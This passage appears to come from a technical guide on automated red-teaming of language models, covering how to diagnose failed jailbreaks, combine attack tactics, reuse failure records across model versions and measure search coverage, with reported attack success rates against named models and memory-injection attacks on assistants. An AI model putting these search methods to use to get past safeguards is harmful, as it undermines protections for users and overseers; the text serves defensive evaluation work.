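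Before using a graded score, a team should check that a higher score means a more harmful response. Schwinn and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and found no consistent relationship, even after averaging the scores of several judges. If responses that score 0.6 are no more harmful than those that score 0.4, a search that prefers the higher-scoring ones is selecting on noise.

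### Diagnosing a failure and writing the next attack

A verdict or a score doesn't show why an attempt failed, so some systems ask a language model for a diagnosis. Kang and colleagues tested where this diagnosis should come from. Their targets were agents in simulated workplaces, such as a telecoms company. The judge checked whether the agent had actually carried out the malicious goal, which avoids many of the problems of judging text. After each failure, a critic explained the failure and a proposer wrote the next attack. All the roles used the same underlying model, running either in the target's own session, which contained everything the target had just seen and done, or in a separate one.

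| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attack | ASR per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target was a better critic than an outsider, probably because it had information the outsider lacked. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from its session before asking for the diagnosis, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often.

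The target was bad at proposing attacks, partly because it sometimes refused to write them. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when the target had to write the next attack itself. A program that logged those refusals as failed attacks would make the target look more robust than it is. But refusals don't fully explain the poor results. With GPT-5.1 in one agent framework, only 3.6% of tasks involved a refusal, yet the success rate for direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The target apparently wrote weaker attacks than it should have, given its own diagnosis.

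The result applies to the target's session, not to language models in general, since a fresh session of the same model wrote good attacks. The target's weakness at proposing attacks also seems smaller on a newer model. In a follow-up on GPT-5.5, it was still best in all four settings to have the target diagnose and a separate session write the attacks. But having the target do both jobs beat using two separate sessions in three of the four settings, which reverses the order of the first and last rows of the table.

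A diagnosis of why an attack failed is the closest thing in red-teaming to a solver's conflict analysis, and it could help a team decide how much of a combination to avoid. Unlike conflict analysis, it is not guaranteed to be correct. Kang and colleagues measured whether the diagnoses led to better attacks but not whether they were true, and a plausible but wrong diagnosis would lead to a bad rule.

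## Whether one failed combination predicts others

When a constraint solver rules out a partial choice, it also rules out every larger choice that contains it. If packages A and F can't run together, the solver never needs to check A and F with B, or with B and C. Nogoods are useful mainly because of this property. A red team would want a rule against one pair of framing and language to work the same way, since the rule removes all 50 combinations, out of 2,400, that contain the pair.

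A language model can break the pattern. Imagine a target with two defences, one that reacts to suspicious wording and one that reacts to a suspicious purpose. Tactic A gets a request past the first, tactic B gets it past the second, and a harmful request has to get past both:

| Tactics in the prompt | Past the wording defence | Past the purpose defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Refusal |
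| A | Yes | No | Refusal |
| B | No | Yes | Refusal |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Success |

Suppose tactics A and B each fail alone, and the only attack that works combines them. A program that banned each tactic after it failed alone would never try that combination. If the program had 12 tactics to choose from, those two bans would remove 21 of the 66 possible pairs.

If an attempt with A alone fails, that shows only that A didn't work without B. The solver's rule "never A with F" comes from a proof that doesn't involve B, so it holds with or without B. A red team has no such proof, so it has to learn from experiments how often a failure carries over to larger combinations.

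### Strong combinations of weaker methods

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies attack methods to a prompt one after another. Its library contains methods from earlier research and methods that a language model wrote based on recent papers. A memory stores the success rate of each method and each combination, and another language model uses it to choose what to try next.

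Most of the combinations the system came to reuse included methods that had low success rates on their own. Zhou and colleagues tested the ten best combinations separately on HarmBench goals, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target. The best one combined Pliny, a jailbreak prompt written by a human expert, with ArtPrompt, an encoding method. Its attack success rate per goal was 83%, compared with 63% for Pliny alone and 40% for ArtPrompt alone.

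The individual success rates are "low" only in relative terms. The six methods for which Zhou and colleagues list individual rates succeeded on 31% to 63% of goals, so none of them always failed. The averages also don't show whether combining Pliny and ArtPrompt worked on any goal where both had failed separately. If the two methods succeeded on different goals, using each separately could be enough to cover every goal. If their successes were independent, at least one of them would work on 78% of goals, which is not far below the combination's 83%.

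The system is also unlikely to discover pairs like A and B in the table above, because a tactic that works only in a pair would have trouble getting into the library. When a newly written method succeeds on less than 30% of a set of validation goals, the program sends it back for reworking before adding it.

Keeping results for combinations seems to help. Against GPT-4o, the full system had an attack success rate per goal of 69%, compared with 43% without the memory and 12% when the system chose methods at random. But the memory also holds examples of similar past goals, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test the combination records separately.

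### All 132 pairs of twelve tactics

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested combinations more systematically. They took twelve simple ways of rewriting a harmful request, such as translation, paraphrase and role play, and applied every pair in both orders. They tried the resulting 132 combinations on 520 requests against three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model). They counted a pair as successful if both rewrites were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair had a higher ASR than either rewrite alone.

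Most pairs of rewrites did no better than the stronger rewrite alone, and some did worse because the two rewrites interfered with each other. A small fraction did better. The pairs that helped varied greatly from target to target.

This is decent support for giving a pair low priority when both of its tactics have done badly alone, but poor support for banning it, because some such pairs do work and tests of single tactics can't reveal them.

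Some of the exceptions may not be real. Bugnot and colleagues calculate a pair's ASR only on the requests for which both rewrites survived, but compare it with each single rewrite's ASR on all 520. If the rewrites survive more often on easy requests, a pair can score higher than its parts without being more effective. Their definition also sets no minimum margin, so a few of the 132 pairs would probably beat their parts by chance.

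Checking that each rewrite survives is also useful for failure records, because a second rewrite can erase the first, for example when a paraphrase removes an earlier disguise. A log would then list a failure for tactics A and B together, although the prompt sent to the target contained only B. A program that stores failures by combination should record the tactics present in the final prompt rather than those it asked the attacker to use.

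Tactics can interfere with each other, so a failed pair can contain a tactic that works well alone. A team therefore can't attribute the pair's failure to either tactic without further tests.

### Finding the part that matters

Software testers have methods for this, but they use "fail" in the opposite sense. In software testing, a test fails when it triggers a fault in the program, which corresponds to a successful attack in red-teaming.

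Testers look for a minimal failure-causing combination, the smallest set of values that triggers the fault regardless of the other values. For example, if a program crashes whenever a certain browser is used with a certain printer driver, on any operating system, the browser and driver form such a combination. In red-teaming, it would be the smallest set of factor values that makes an attack work.

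Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt set out in *Simplifying and isolating failure-inducing input*, reduces an input that causes a fault to a smaller one that still causes it. It splits the input into parts and tests each part alone. If one part still triggers the fault, it discards the rest and splits that part again. If no part does, it tries removing one part at a time, and then repeats the process with smaller parts. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the fault disappear.

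Red teams can study a successful prompt by removing its tactics one by one, but this doesn't work directly on a refused prompt. The target will usually keep refusing until only the plain request is left, so the team learns nothing about the tactics. To find out why a prompt failed, the team needs a similar prompt that worked. It can then change one into the other step by step and see which change flips the result.

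### The procedure on 2,400 combinations

Suppose a red team's only successful prompt is about financial fraud and uses a fictional story, in Portuguese, over three turns. Unknown to the team, every prompt with a fictional story in Portuguese works and no other prompt does. With only four factors, the team can skip the splitting and change one factor at a time, keeping each change if the attack still works and restoring the old value if it doesn't.

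If working prompts worked every time, this would take four attempts. But suppose they work only 30% of the time. One refusal after a change then proves little, so the team makes up to nine attempts after each change and stops at the first success:

| Factor changed | Result | Attempts if the attack always works | Average attempts if it works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Still works | 1 | 3.2 |
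| Framing | Stops working | 1 | 9 |
| Language | Stops working | 1 | 9 |
| Length | Still works | 1 | 3.2 |
| Total | | 4 | 24.4 |

The team concludes that framing and language matter and that topic and length don't. It has a 4% chance of wrongly concluding that topic matters, because an attack with a 30% success rate fails nine times in a row that often. The chance is the same for length, so the whole procedure gives the right answer about 92% of the time.

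At 24 attempts per success, the team could analyse about 12 successes with its entire budget of 300 attempts. Weaker attacks take more attempts. If the attack works 10% of the time, the team needs up to 29 attempts per change to keep the error below 5%, and the average total rises to 77 attempts per success.

Language may also look irrelevant if the team replaces Portuguese with Polish and the weakness affects both, because the attack will still succeed. English, or any other language in which the same prompt has repeatedly failed, is a safer replacement. The conclusion covers 50 combinations, but the team has seen only three of them succeed: the original, the one with a new topic, and the one with a new topic and a new length. The team would be wise to try a few more before treating all 50 as vulnerable.

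Testers can also choose all their tests in advance. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes locating arrays, which are related to covering arrays (test sets that include every pair or larger group of values at least once). In a locating array, each combination that might cause a fault appears in a different set of tests, so testers can identify the cause from which tests fail. The paper recommends locating arrays partly because some testing environments, such as those with random results, don't support choosing each test based on the previous result.

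A fixed set of tests doesn't remove the randomness in most language models' results. A chance refusal changes the pattern of successes and can point to the wrong cause. Repeating each step, as in the table, is probably simpler for a red team. Most constructions of locating arrays also assume a single cause, but a model may well have several weaknesses.

### Testing several tactics at once

Group testing began as a way to screen blood. A laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture once. A negative result clears everyone in the group, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each person individually. A red team could similarly put several tactics into one prompt and drop all of them if the prompt fails.

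If two of 64 tactics work alone and test results are certain, testing the tactics one at a time requires 64 attempts. Testing them in eight groups of eight requires 8 attempts, plus at most 16 more to test each tactic in the groups that work, for a total of at most 24.

When results are random, both approaches take more attempts, but testing in groups still takes fewer. If a working tactic succeeds 30% of the time, and the team again allows nine attempts before giving up, testing tactics individually takes about 564 attempts. Testing them in groups takes about 193 if the two working tactics are in different groups.

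Group testing looks like a bad way to decide which tactics to ban, mainly because tactics can interfere with each other. The calculation assumes that a group containing a working tactic succeeds as often as that tactic would alone. Pooled blood samples nearly meet this assumption when the mixture isn't too dilute, but Bugnot and colleagues found that even two rewrites often interfere with each other. If the other seven tactics in a group cut a working tactic's success rate from 30% to 5%, the group will fail all nine attempts 63% of the time, and the team will drop the working tactic along with the rest.

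### Failures on similar requests

A search can also generalise between similar requests. If a request about forged bank letters fails, a program could predict that one about forged invoices will fail too, even if the two prompts share no tactic. The Capital One bandit does this using embeddings.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* tests how much this depends on the embeddings. One version of the bandit used embeddings from SBERT, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together and other texts far apart. Two other versions used BERT, an older model without that training. Against Mistral-7B, the SBERT version learned faster and reached a higher success rate, about 78% by the end of the run. The paper plots the BERT versions' success rates but doesn't state their final values.

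If a result had no bearing on similar requests, the choice of embeddings should have made little difference. So the experiment is good evidence that results carry over between texts with similar meanings, at least on that target. But it doesn't separate the effect of successes from that of failures, and the bandit may have gained more from staying close to past successes than from avoiding past failures.

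Results may carry over better between topics than between tactics. As the exploitative bandit learned about Mistral-7B, it narrowed the range of harmful queries it used, but it still used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, compared with about 500 for random combination. The researchers suggest that their targets have defences against certain kinds of query but not necessarily against certain kinds of tactic. If so, a failed attempt is better evidence against its topic than against its tactic, and it is a mistake for a program to lower the priority of both equally after each failure.

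### Records from another model

The Capital One researchers also tested whether what a bandit learns on one model is useful on another. They trained bandits for 10,000 trials on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then ran each one for 5,000 trials on the other model without further training. These are the ASRs per attempt:

| Target | Setting | Random combination | Trained on the other model | Trained on this model |
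|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Exploratory | 0.088 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploitative | 0.088 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Mistral-7B | Exploratory | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.363 |
| Mistral-7B | Exploitative | 0.252 | 0.555 | 0.567 |

Every transferred bandit beat random combination, and one beat the bandit trained on the target itself. However, the comparison slightly favors the transferred bandits, because they had already finished training. The figures for the target's own bandit, in the last column, cover all 10,000 training trials, including the early ones before it had learned anything. The loss from transfer is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

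A record from another model is thus a useful starting point for ranking which combinations to try, but it would be a bad basis for excluding any. The exploitative bandit trained on Mistral-7B had little more than half the success rate of the one trained on Llama-3-70B, so it must have missed many combinations that Llama-3-70B was vulnerable to.

How well a record transfers probably also depends on the kind of attack. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, found that some generalise well across models, while others that draw on human insight exploit the weaknesses of particular models.

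### Records from an older version

If each new version of a model resists every attack the previous version resisted, and others besides, recorded failures stay valid and only recorded successes go out of date.

OpenAI's results mostly fit this picture. Wallace and colleagues collected attacks from GPT-Red's training run and replayed them on versions of GPT-5 that had not been part of it. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier versions. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red against each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, each version also resisted it better than the one before. But OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red and its precursors since GPT-5.2, so steady improvement against those attacks is expected and doesn't show that the models improved against every other kind.

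Anthropic's models give a different result. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of them on 7,826 harmful goals. He ran TAP and a persuasion method on all three models, and a panel of five language models judged the apparent successes. At least four of the five had to agree before a response counted as harmful. These are the shares of goals on which each method succeeded:

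| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst. The change from Fable 5 is most striking for persuasion, which makes a single attempt with no feedback from the target. Persuasion failed on 7,793 of 7,826 goals against Fable 5, and few red teams would have kept trying it after that. A team that also skipped it against Fable 5.1 would have missed 597 successes.

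Robustness also improved on some goals and worsened on others. On child safety goals, TAP's success rate fell from about 10% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. On psychological manipulation, the two methods together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. On exploit development, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 but had no confirmed successes against either Fable model.

The size of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both methods about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than TAP. He also says the gap on TAP disappears when only attempts that drew a response are counted, but his table shows 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1 on that measure. His argument is still partly supported, because the same measure for persuasion rose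 much more, from 0.69% to 9.50%. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this.

Even if the new attacker explains part of the change, old failures are still a poor guide, because some of the 7,793 failures would reflect the old attacker's weakness rather than Fable 5's strength. A failure record can go out of date when a team upgrades its attacker, even if the target stays the same.

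### Expiry dates and retesting

Each failure record should include the date and the versions of the target, the attacker and the judge. A change in any of these three models is a better reason to reconsider a banned combination than a fixed number of months passing. A fixed expiry date is still useful for commercial services, because a provider can change a filter or a system prompt without changing the model's name.

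Most attacks that failed before a model update would probably still fail after it, so deleting every recorded failure would waste information. A program that keeps tallies can reduce its failure counts instead. Suppose a framing has failed 200 times without a success, so Thompson sampling gives it Beta(1, 201) and an expected success rate of 0.5%. If the program keeps a tenth of the failures after an update, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 21) and the expected rate rises to 4.5%. The program then tries the framing some more, and if those attempts fail too, the expected rate soon falls again. One tenth is arbitrary, and a team could adjust it after seeing how much past updates changed its results.

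Retesting takes fewer attempts than building the original record. If a method's success rate has risen to 7.63%, as it did for persuasion on Fable 5.1, then 38 attempts on randomly chosen goals have a 95% chance of at least one success. A budget of 300 attempts would almost cover 38 for each of the 8 framings, but only about six for each of the 48 pairs of framing and language. The team would therefore have to retest broad groups first, then test more narrowly within the groups where an attack succeeded.

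The goals for a retest should cover every category of harm, because a model can improve in one while getting worse in another. A team that retested persuasion only on privacy goals would have found a success rate of about 1% on Fable 5.1 and would probably have left the ban in place.

Resending prompts that have worked before can help a team notice unannounced changes to a service. If a prompt has worked 80% of the time, three failures in a row have less than a 1% chance of happening by luck, so a weekly check would need only three attempts. But this check only detects when the target becomes stricter. To find out whether it has become more lenient, the team has to send prompts of the kinds that used to fail.

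## How to measure what the search has covered

The more tests a red team skips, the less it can conclude about the target as a whole, so it has to measure its coverage. Coverage can mean the share of possible tests the team has tried (coverage of inputs) or the share of the target's vulnerabilities it has found (coverage of vulnerabilities). If a team makes 300 attempts in the example with 2,400 combinations and never repeats one, its coverage of inputs is 12.5%. It can't calculate its coverage of vulnerabilities, because it doesn't know how many the target has.

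A team can cover every input and still miss a weakness. Suppose that one pair of framing and language works 1% of the time, and the team tries each of the 2,400 combinations once. Fifty of those attempts use that pair, and there is a 60% chance that all 50 fail.

The attack success rate measures neither kind of coverage. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, compares defences by success rate and by the number of distinct vulnerabilities they remove. PI-Guard lowered the success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

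A success rate may also reflect only one version of an attack. Many jailbreaks have settings, such as the number of conversation rounds, and different settings work on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. Across two families of attack and three open models, union coverage was 18 to 33 percentage points above the success rate of the best single setting. Some of that gap may be due to luck, since trying more settings means more attempts per request.

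### Covering arrays

Software testers use covering arrays to spread a small number of tests over a large space. A covering array includes every pair of values from different factors at least once, and arrays of higher strength cover groups of three or more values in the same way.

The 2,400 combinations contain 308 pairs of values:

| Factors | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Topic and framing | 10 × 8 = 80 |
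| Topic and language | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Topic and length | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Framing and language | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| Framing and length | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Language and length | 6 × 5 = 30 |

The team needs at least 80 attempts, because there are 80 pairs of topic and framing and each attempt contains only one of them. Counting all 308 pairs together gives a lower minimum of 52, since each attempt covers six pairs, one from each row. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. If no combinations are forbidden, the minimum number of tests in an array is at least the product of the numbers of values in its two largest factors for pairs, or its three largest for triples.

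In this example, 80 attempts are also enough. Number the topics from 0 to 9, the framings from 0 to 7, the languages from 0 to 5 and the lengths from 0 to 4. Then make one attempt for each pair of topic *i* and framing *j*, with

language = (*i* + *j*) mod 6 and length = (*i* + 2*j*) mod 5,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Every one of the 308 pairs appears at least once.

By comparison, 80 combinations drawn at random would leave about 71 of the 308 pairs untested. With 300 random draws, only two or three pairs would remain untested. A covering array therefore helps most when the budget is very small, or when the attacker would otherwise keep returning to a few combinations.

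Testers concentrate on pairs because most faults in ordinary software involve few factors. Qin and colleagues cite studies of fault reports in which testing all pairs would have detected over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. Language models may not follow this pattern. If a weakness needs a particular topic, framing and language together, the 80 attempts have a one in six chance of including it. Covering every triple would take at least 480 attempts, which exceeds the budget of 300. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) note that for this reason testers typically combine covering arrays with other methods, such as random testing.

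Bans make arrays harder to build. Serra, Guan and colleagues explain in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) that even for on-off factors, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Testers often build an array without the bans and then alter it, which can leave gaps. For example, if the red team excludes a trust-building framing from one-turn conversations, two of its 80 attempts are no longer allowed. Deleting them would leave two permitted pairs of topic and framing untested. The team could lengthen the two conversations instead, but would then have to check that one-turn conversations still appear with every topic and language.

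### One attempt per pair is not enough

A covering array guarantees that each pair appears in at least one test. One test is usually enough to reveal a fault in ordinary software, because a faulty pair tends to cause the same crash every time. But a language model that samples its responses may refuse the one prompt that contains the weak pair, then comply with the next prompt that contains it.

Each pair of framing and language appears once or twice among the 80 attempts, so the team has a 49% to 70% chance of missing a pair that works 30% of the time. Running the array three times would take 240 attempts and still leave a 12% to 34% chance of missing it. For a pair of topic and framing that works 10% of the time, the team would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testing all 80 pairs of topic and framing 29 times each would take 2,320 attempts, almost as many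 as trying every combination once.

A team that can run the array more than once should build a different one each time. Each pair is then tested alongside new values of the other factors, and a single badly written prompt has less effect on the results.

### Failures that reduced test suites miss

Measuring how much a small set of tests misses requires running the full set as well. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about images. In their tests, a model fails when it gives a wrong answer or ignores the required format, so a failure corresponds to a successful attack in red-teaming.

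They damaged the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each kind of damage had four strengths. That gives 20 versions of the image and 20 of the question, or 400 combinations, for each of 1,500 questions. Wan and Wang ran them all on four open-weight models. They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and with only the image or only the text damaged, and checked how many still failed somewhere among the 400 combinations:

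| Tests the question had passed | Still failed elsewhere, Qwen2.5-VL | Still failed elsewhere, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 with one kind of damage | 28.70% | 25.84% |
| Those 40, plus 25 combinations at maximum strength | 14.06% | 11.43% |
| Those 40, plus 100 combinations at equal strengths | 8.11% | 7.05% |

Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combination tests failed, so an average success rate would have made both models look nearly perfect. Chance doesn't explain these failures, because about 90% of the failed tests failed again when Wan and Wang reran them, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passed tests failed on the rerun.

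They also compared ways to choose 25 combinations per question. The figures are the shares of vulnerable questions that each choice would have found:

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays beat random choice, but knowing where failures tend to occur helped much more. All 64 arrays had equal coverage, since each included every pair of values, but on Qwen2.5-VL the worst found 41% of the vulnerable questions and the best found 61%.

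The learned order is a good reason to keep records from earlier models, though building the order from scratch took between 327,000 and 420,000 model calls. The models were also small, and Wan and Wang tested accidental damage with greedy decoding rather than deliberate attacks with random sampling. Red-teaming factors such as topic and language have no obvious "maximum strength", so a red team may not be able to use the strongest-first order.

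### Counting filled cells

The simplest way to measure coverage is to sort the tests into a grid and count the cells that contain at least one test. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) applies a grid of 24 cells, each combining a target of attack with a technique, to three public benchmarks, including HarmBench. Together the benchmarks fill at most six cells. No two of them fill the same cell, so the results of one can't be used to check those of another.

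Counting the cells where an attack succeeded comes closer to measuring coverage of vulnerabilities than counting the cells tried, which measures coverage of inputs. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts successes. It attacks assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories between sessions. It combines nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies into 108 pairs, and tests two stages of attack separately. In the inject stage, the attacker tries to plant a malicious instruction in the assistant's stored files. The trigger stage starts with the instruction already there and tests whether the assistant acts on it.

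Li and colleagues found that, without guidance, a generator keeps producing the same few pairs. Their program therefore counts the samples for each pair and instructs the generator to favour pairs with few samples. The first 500 successful samples covered more than 95 of the 108 pairs for the trigger stage and more than 65 for the inject stage.

The empty pairs are hard to interpret. The assistant may have resisted every attempt, the generator may have made too few, or the risk and the strategy may not fit together. Fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of generated inputs, has the same problem. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that no general method can decide whether a piece of code is reachable, so the maximum possible coverage is unknown. A red team can at least record the number of attempts for each empty pair.

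The percentage also depends on how many factors the team counts. Li and colleagues' finished benchmark covers 100 of the 108 pairs, or 93%. But they also vary the stage and the type of file under attack, which gives 9 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 configurations. Only 300 of the benchmark's 330 cases involve stored files, so it can cover at most 28% of these configurations.

The best evidence that filled cells correlate with real failures comes from ordinary software. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests and found that the share of value combinations a set covered predicted how many faults it detected. Wan and Wang's 64 arrays show the limits of that measure for language models.

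### Measuring distance between embeddings

The average embedding distance between attacks needs no grid, which makes it convenient for comparing attackers. But it can rank a narrow set of attacks above a varied one. Suppose one search finds 60 successes in two groups of 30, a distance of 1 apart. Another finds 60 in ten groups of six, each 0.5 from the others. If distances within a group are close to zero, the average is 0.51 for the first search and 0.46 for the second, although the second has found five times as many kinds of attack.

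The evidence that embedding distance tracks real failures is weak, and Yun and colleagues' prompts could score well on such measures while mostly concerning one category of harm. The measure is still useful as a warning, because if the average distance falls during a search, as it did in Tava's experiments, the attacker is probably trying a narrower range of prompts.

### Measuring coverage inside the target

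Another approach is to look at how the target represents each prompt internally. For small neural networks, testers have long used neuron coverage, which in its simplest form is the share of the network's units that a set of tests activates. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most of what a language model's neurons encode has nothing to do with safety, and propose a more selective measure:

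1. They run 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, through the target and save its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.
2. They find the 64 directions along which these hidden states vary most, and treat each direction as a safety concept.
3. For each test prompt, they measure how strongly it activates each concept.
4. They calculate six scores for the whole set of tests. Three concern single concepts, for example how many the tests activate. The other three concern combinations, for example how many pairs of concepts appear together.

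Wei and colleagues then added different kinds of prompts to a plain set of harmful requests from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. A good measure should rise for new attacks and hardly change for rewordings or harmless prompts. These are the average increases over three models:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
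| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |

Neuron coverage rose most when Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts, so it is a bad measure of what a red-teaming search has covered. RACC was much better at ignoring useless tests, but less good at distinguishing successful jailbreaks from the same number of ordinary harmful requests. The gap between those two was only two points on SorryBench.

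RACC also helped pick out attacks that work. Wei and colleagues took a pool in which 70% of attempts had failed and selected half of the batches by how much coverage each one added. The batches selected with RACC contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 88.7 for neuron coverage, and covered about 38 categories of harm instead of 33. This is the most direct evidence here that an internal measure tracks real failures, although the comparison was with neuron coverage, not random selection.

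Like a grid, RACC can undercount harms outside the categories it was built on. Its score was 25% lower when the test prompts came from categories missing from the calibration set than when the categories matched. A search that found a new kind of harm could therefore score lower than one that stayed with familiar kinds. RACC also requires access to the target's internals, which rules out most tests of other companies' models. Wei and colleagues tried it only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

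### Estimating what the search hasn't found

None of these measures gives the number of weaknesses still to find, but a statistical method can estimate how likely the next success is to reveal a new one. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If a team sorts its *N* successes into types, and *n*₁ of the types have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

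chance that the next success is a new type ≈ *n*₁ / *N*.

The number of attack types seen only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next success will be a new type. If one success is removed from the record, its type is missing from the rest only if it appeared once. With 60 successes and 12 types seen once, 12 of the 60 would have been new to the other 59, so the next success has about a 20% chance of being new. If those 60 successes took 300 attempts, the next attempt has about a 4% chance (12/300) of revealing a new type.

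The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the team groups the same 60 successes more coarsely, so that only two types appear once, the estimate drops to about 3%. A team can make its search look almost complete just by merging categories, so the estimate means little without the grouping rule.

Misjudged responses can also inflate the figure, because a false success often resembles no other success and is counted as a type seen once. If five of the 12 types seen once were false successes, the correct figure would be 7/55, or 13%.

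A related formula estimates how many types remain. If *n*₂ types have appeared exactly twice, the number of unseen types is at least roughly

*n*₁² / (2*n*₂).

With 12 types seen once and 6 seen twice, the formula gives 12 unseen types. Both estimates are rough because there are so few successes, and the 20% figure is typically off by about 8 percentage points. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use this kind of formula to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt their search has missed. They warn that the estimate covers only what their own sampling methods could find. Likewise, a red team's estimate excludes any weakness that its attacker would never write a prompt for.

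*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology into fuzzing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. In tests on six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran. Testers can use the methods before finding any bug by counting new pieces of code instead. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that the chance of reaching new code is an upper bound on the chance of revealing a bug. Red teams have no obvious substitute for code coverage, because a harmful response may not be unusual in any way a program can count.

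### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good-Turing estimation assumes that all successes are independent draws from the same distribution. An attacker that learns from its results keeps changing that distribution, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose an attacker's first 20 successes include ten types seen only once, which gives an estimated 50% chance that the next success will be a new type. The attacker then narrows its search, and its next 40 successes all belong to two types it had already found several times. The estimate is now 10/60, or 17%. That is too high for the narrowed attacker, which has almost no chance of finding a new type, and too low for the original attacker, which would still have about a 50% chance.

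A search that moves on after the first success of each type has the opposite problem. Every type appears only once, so the estimate stays at 100% even when nothing is left to find.

Most work on this problem concerns greybox fuzzers, which save inputs that reach new code and mutate them further. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a specific error rises during such a search, and introduces two classes of estimator that account for this. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) summarizes this work as showing that earlier methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk. Other researchers have suggested that the bias is smallest when the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability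 in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) notes that this has been hard to test because the true maximum is usually unknown.

These corrections may not carry over to red-teaming. An attacker may build on its successes, as a greybox fuzzer does, but it can also avoid its failures, rewrite its own instructions or change its weights.

A red team can check its estimates for bias by comparing them with later results, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes for fuzzing. If the team estimates a 20% chance that a successful attack will be of a new type, the next 20 successes should include about four new types. If they include none, the search has probably narrowed.

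It can also set aside part of its budget for random tests. Out of 300 attempts, it might make 60 with combinations drawn at random from all 2,400, ignoring every ban and keeping the attacker unchanged. The Good-Turing assumption then roughly holds for those 60. If the bans cover 600 combinations, about 15 of the random attempts will use banned ones. Even if all 15 fail, the average success rate among the banned combinations could still be as high as 18%, so this check would catch only a serious mistake.

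### How skipping changes the success rate

Avoiding failed attempts raises a team's attack success rate (ASR) even if the team finds no additional vulnerabilities. Suppose 30 of 300 planned attempts would succeed, an ASR of 10% per attempt. If the team correctly predicts that 100 of the attempts would fail and skips them, it has 30 successes in 200 attempts. Its ASR rises to 15%, although the target is no weaker and the team has found the same vulnerabilities.

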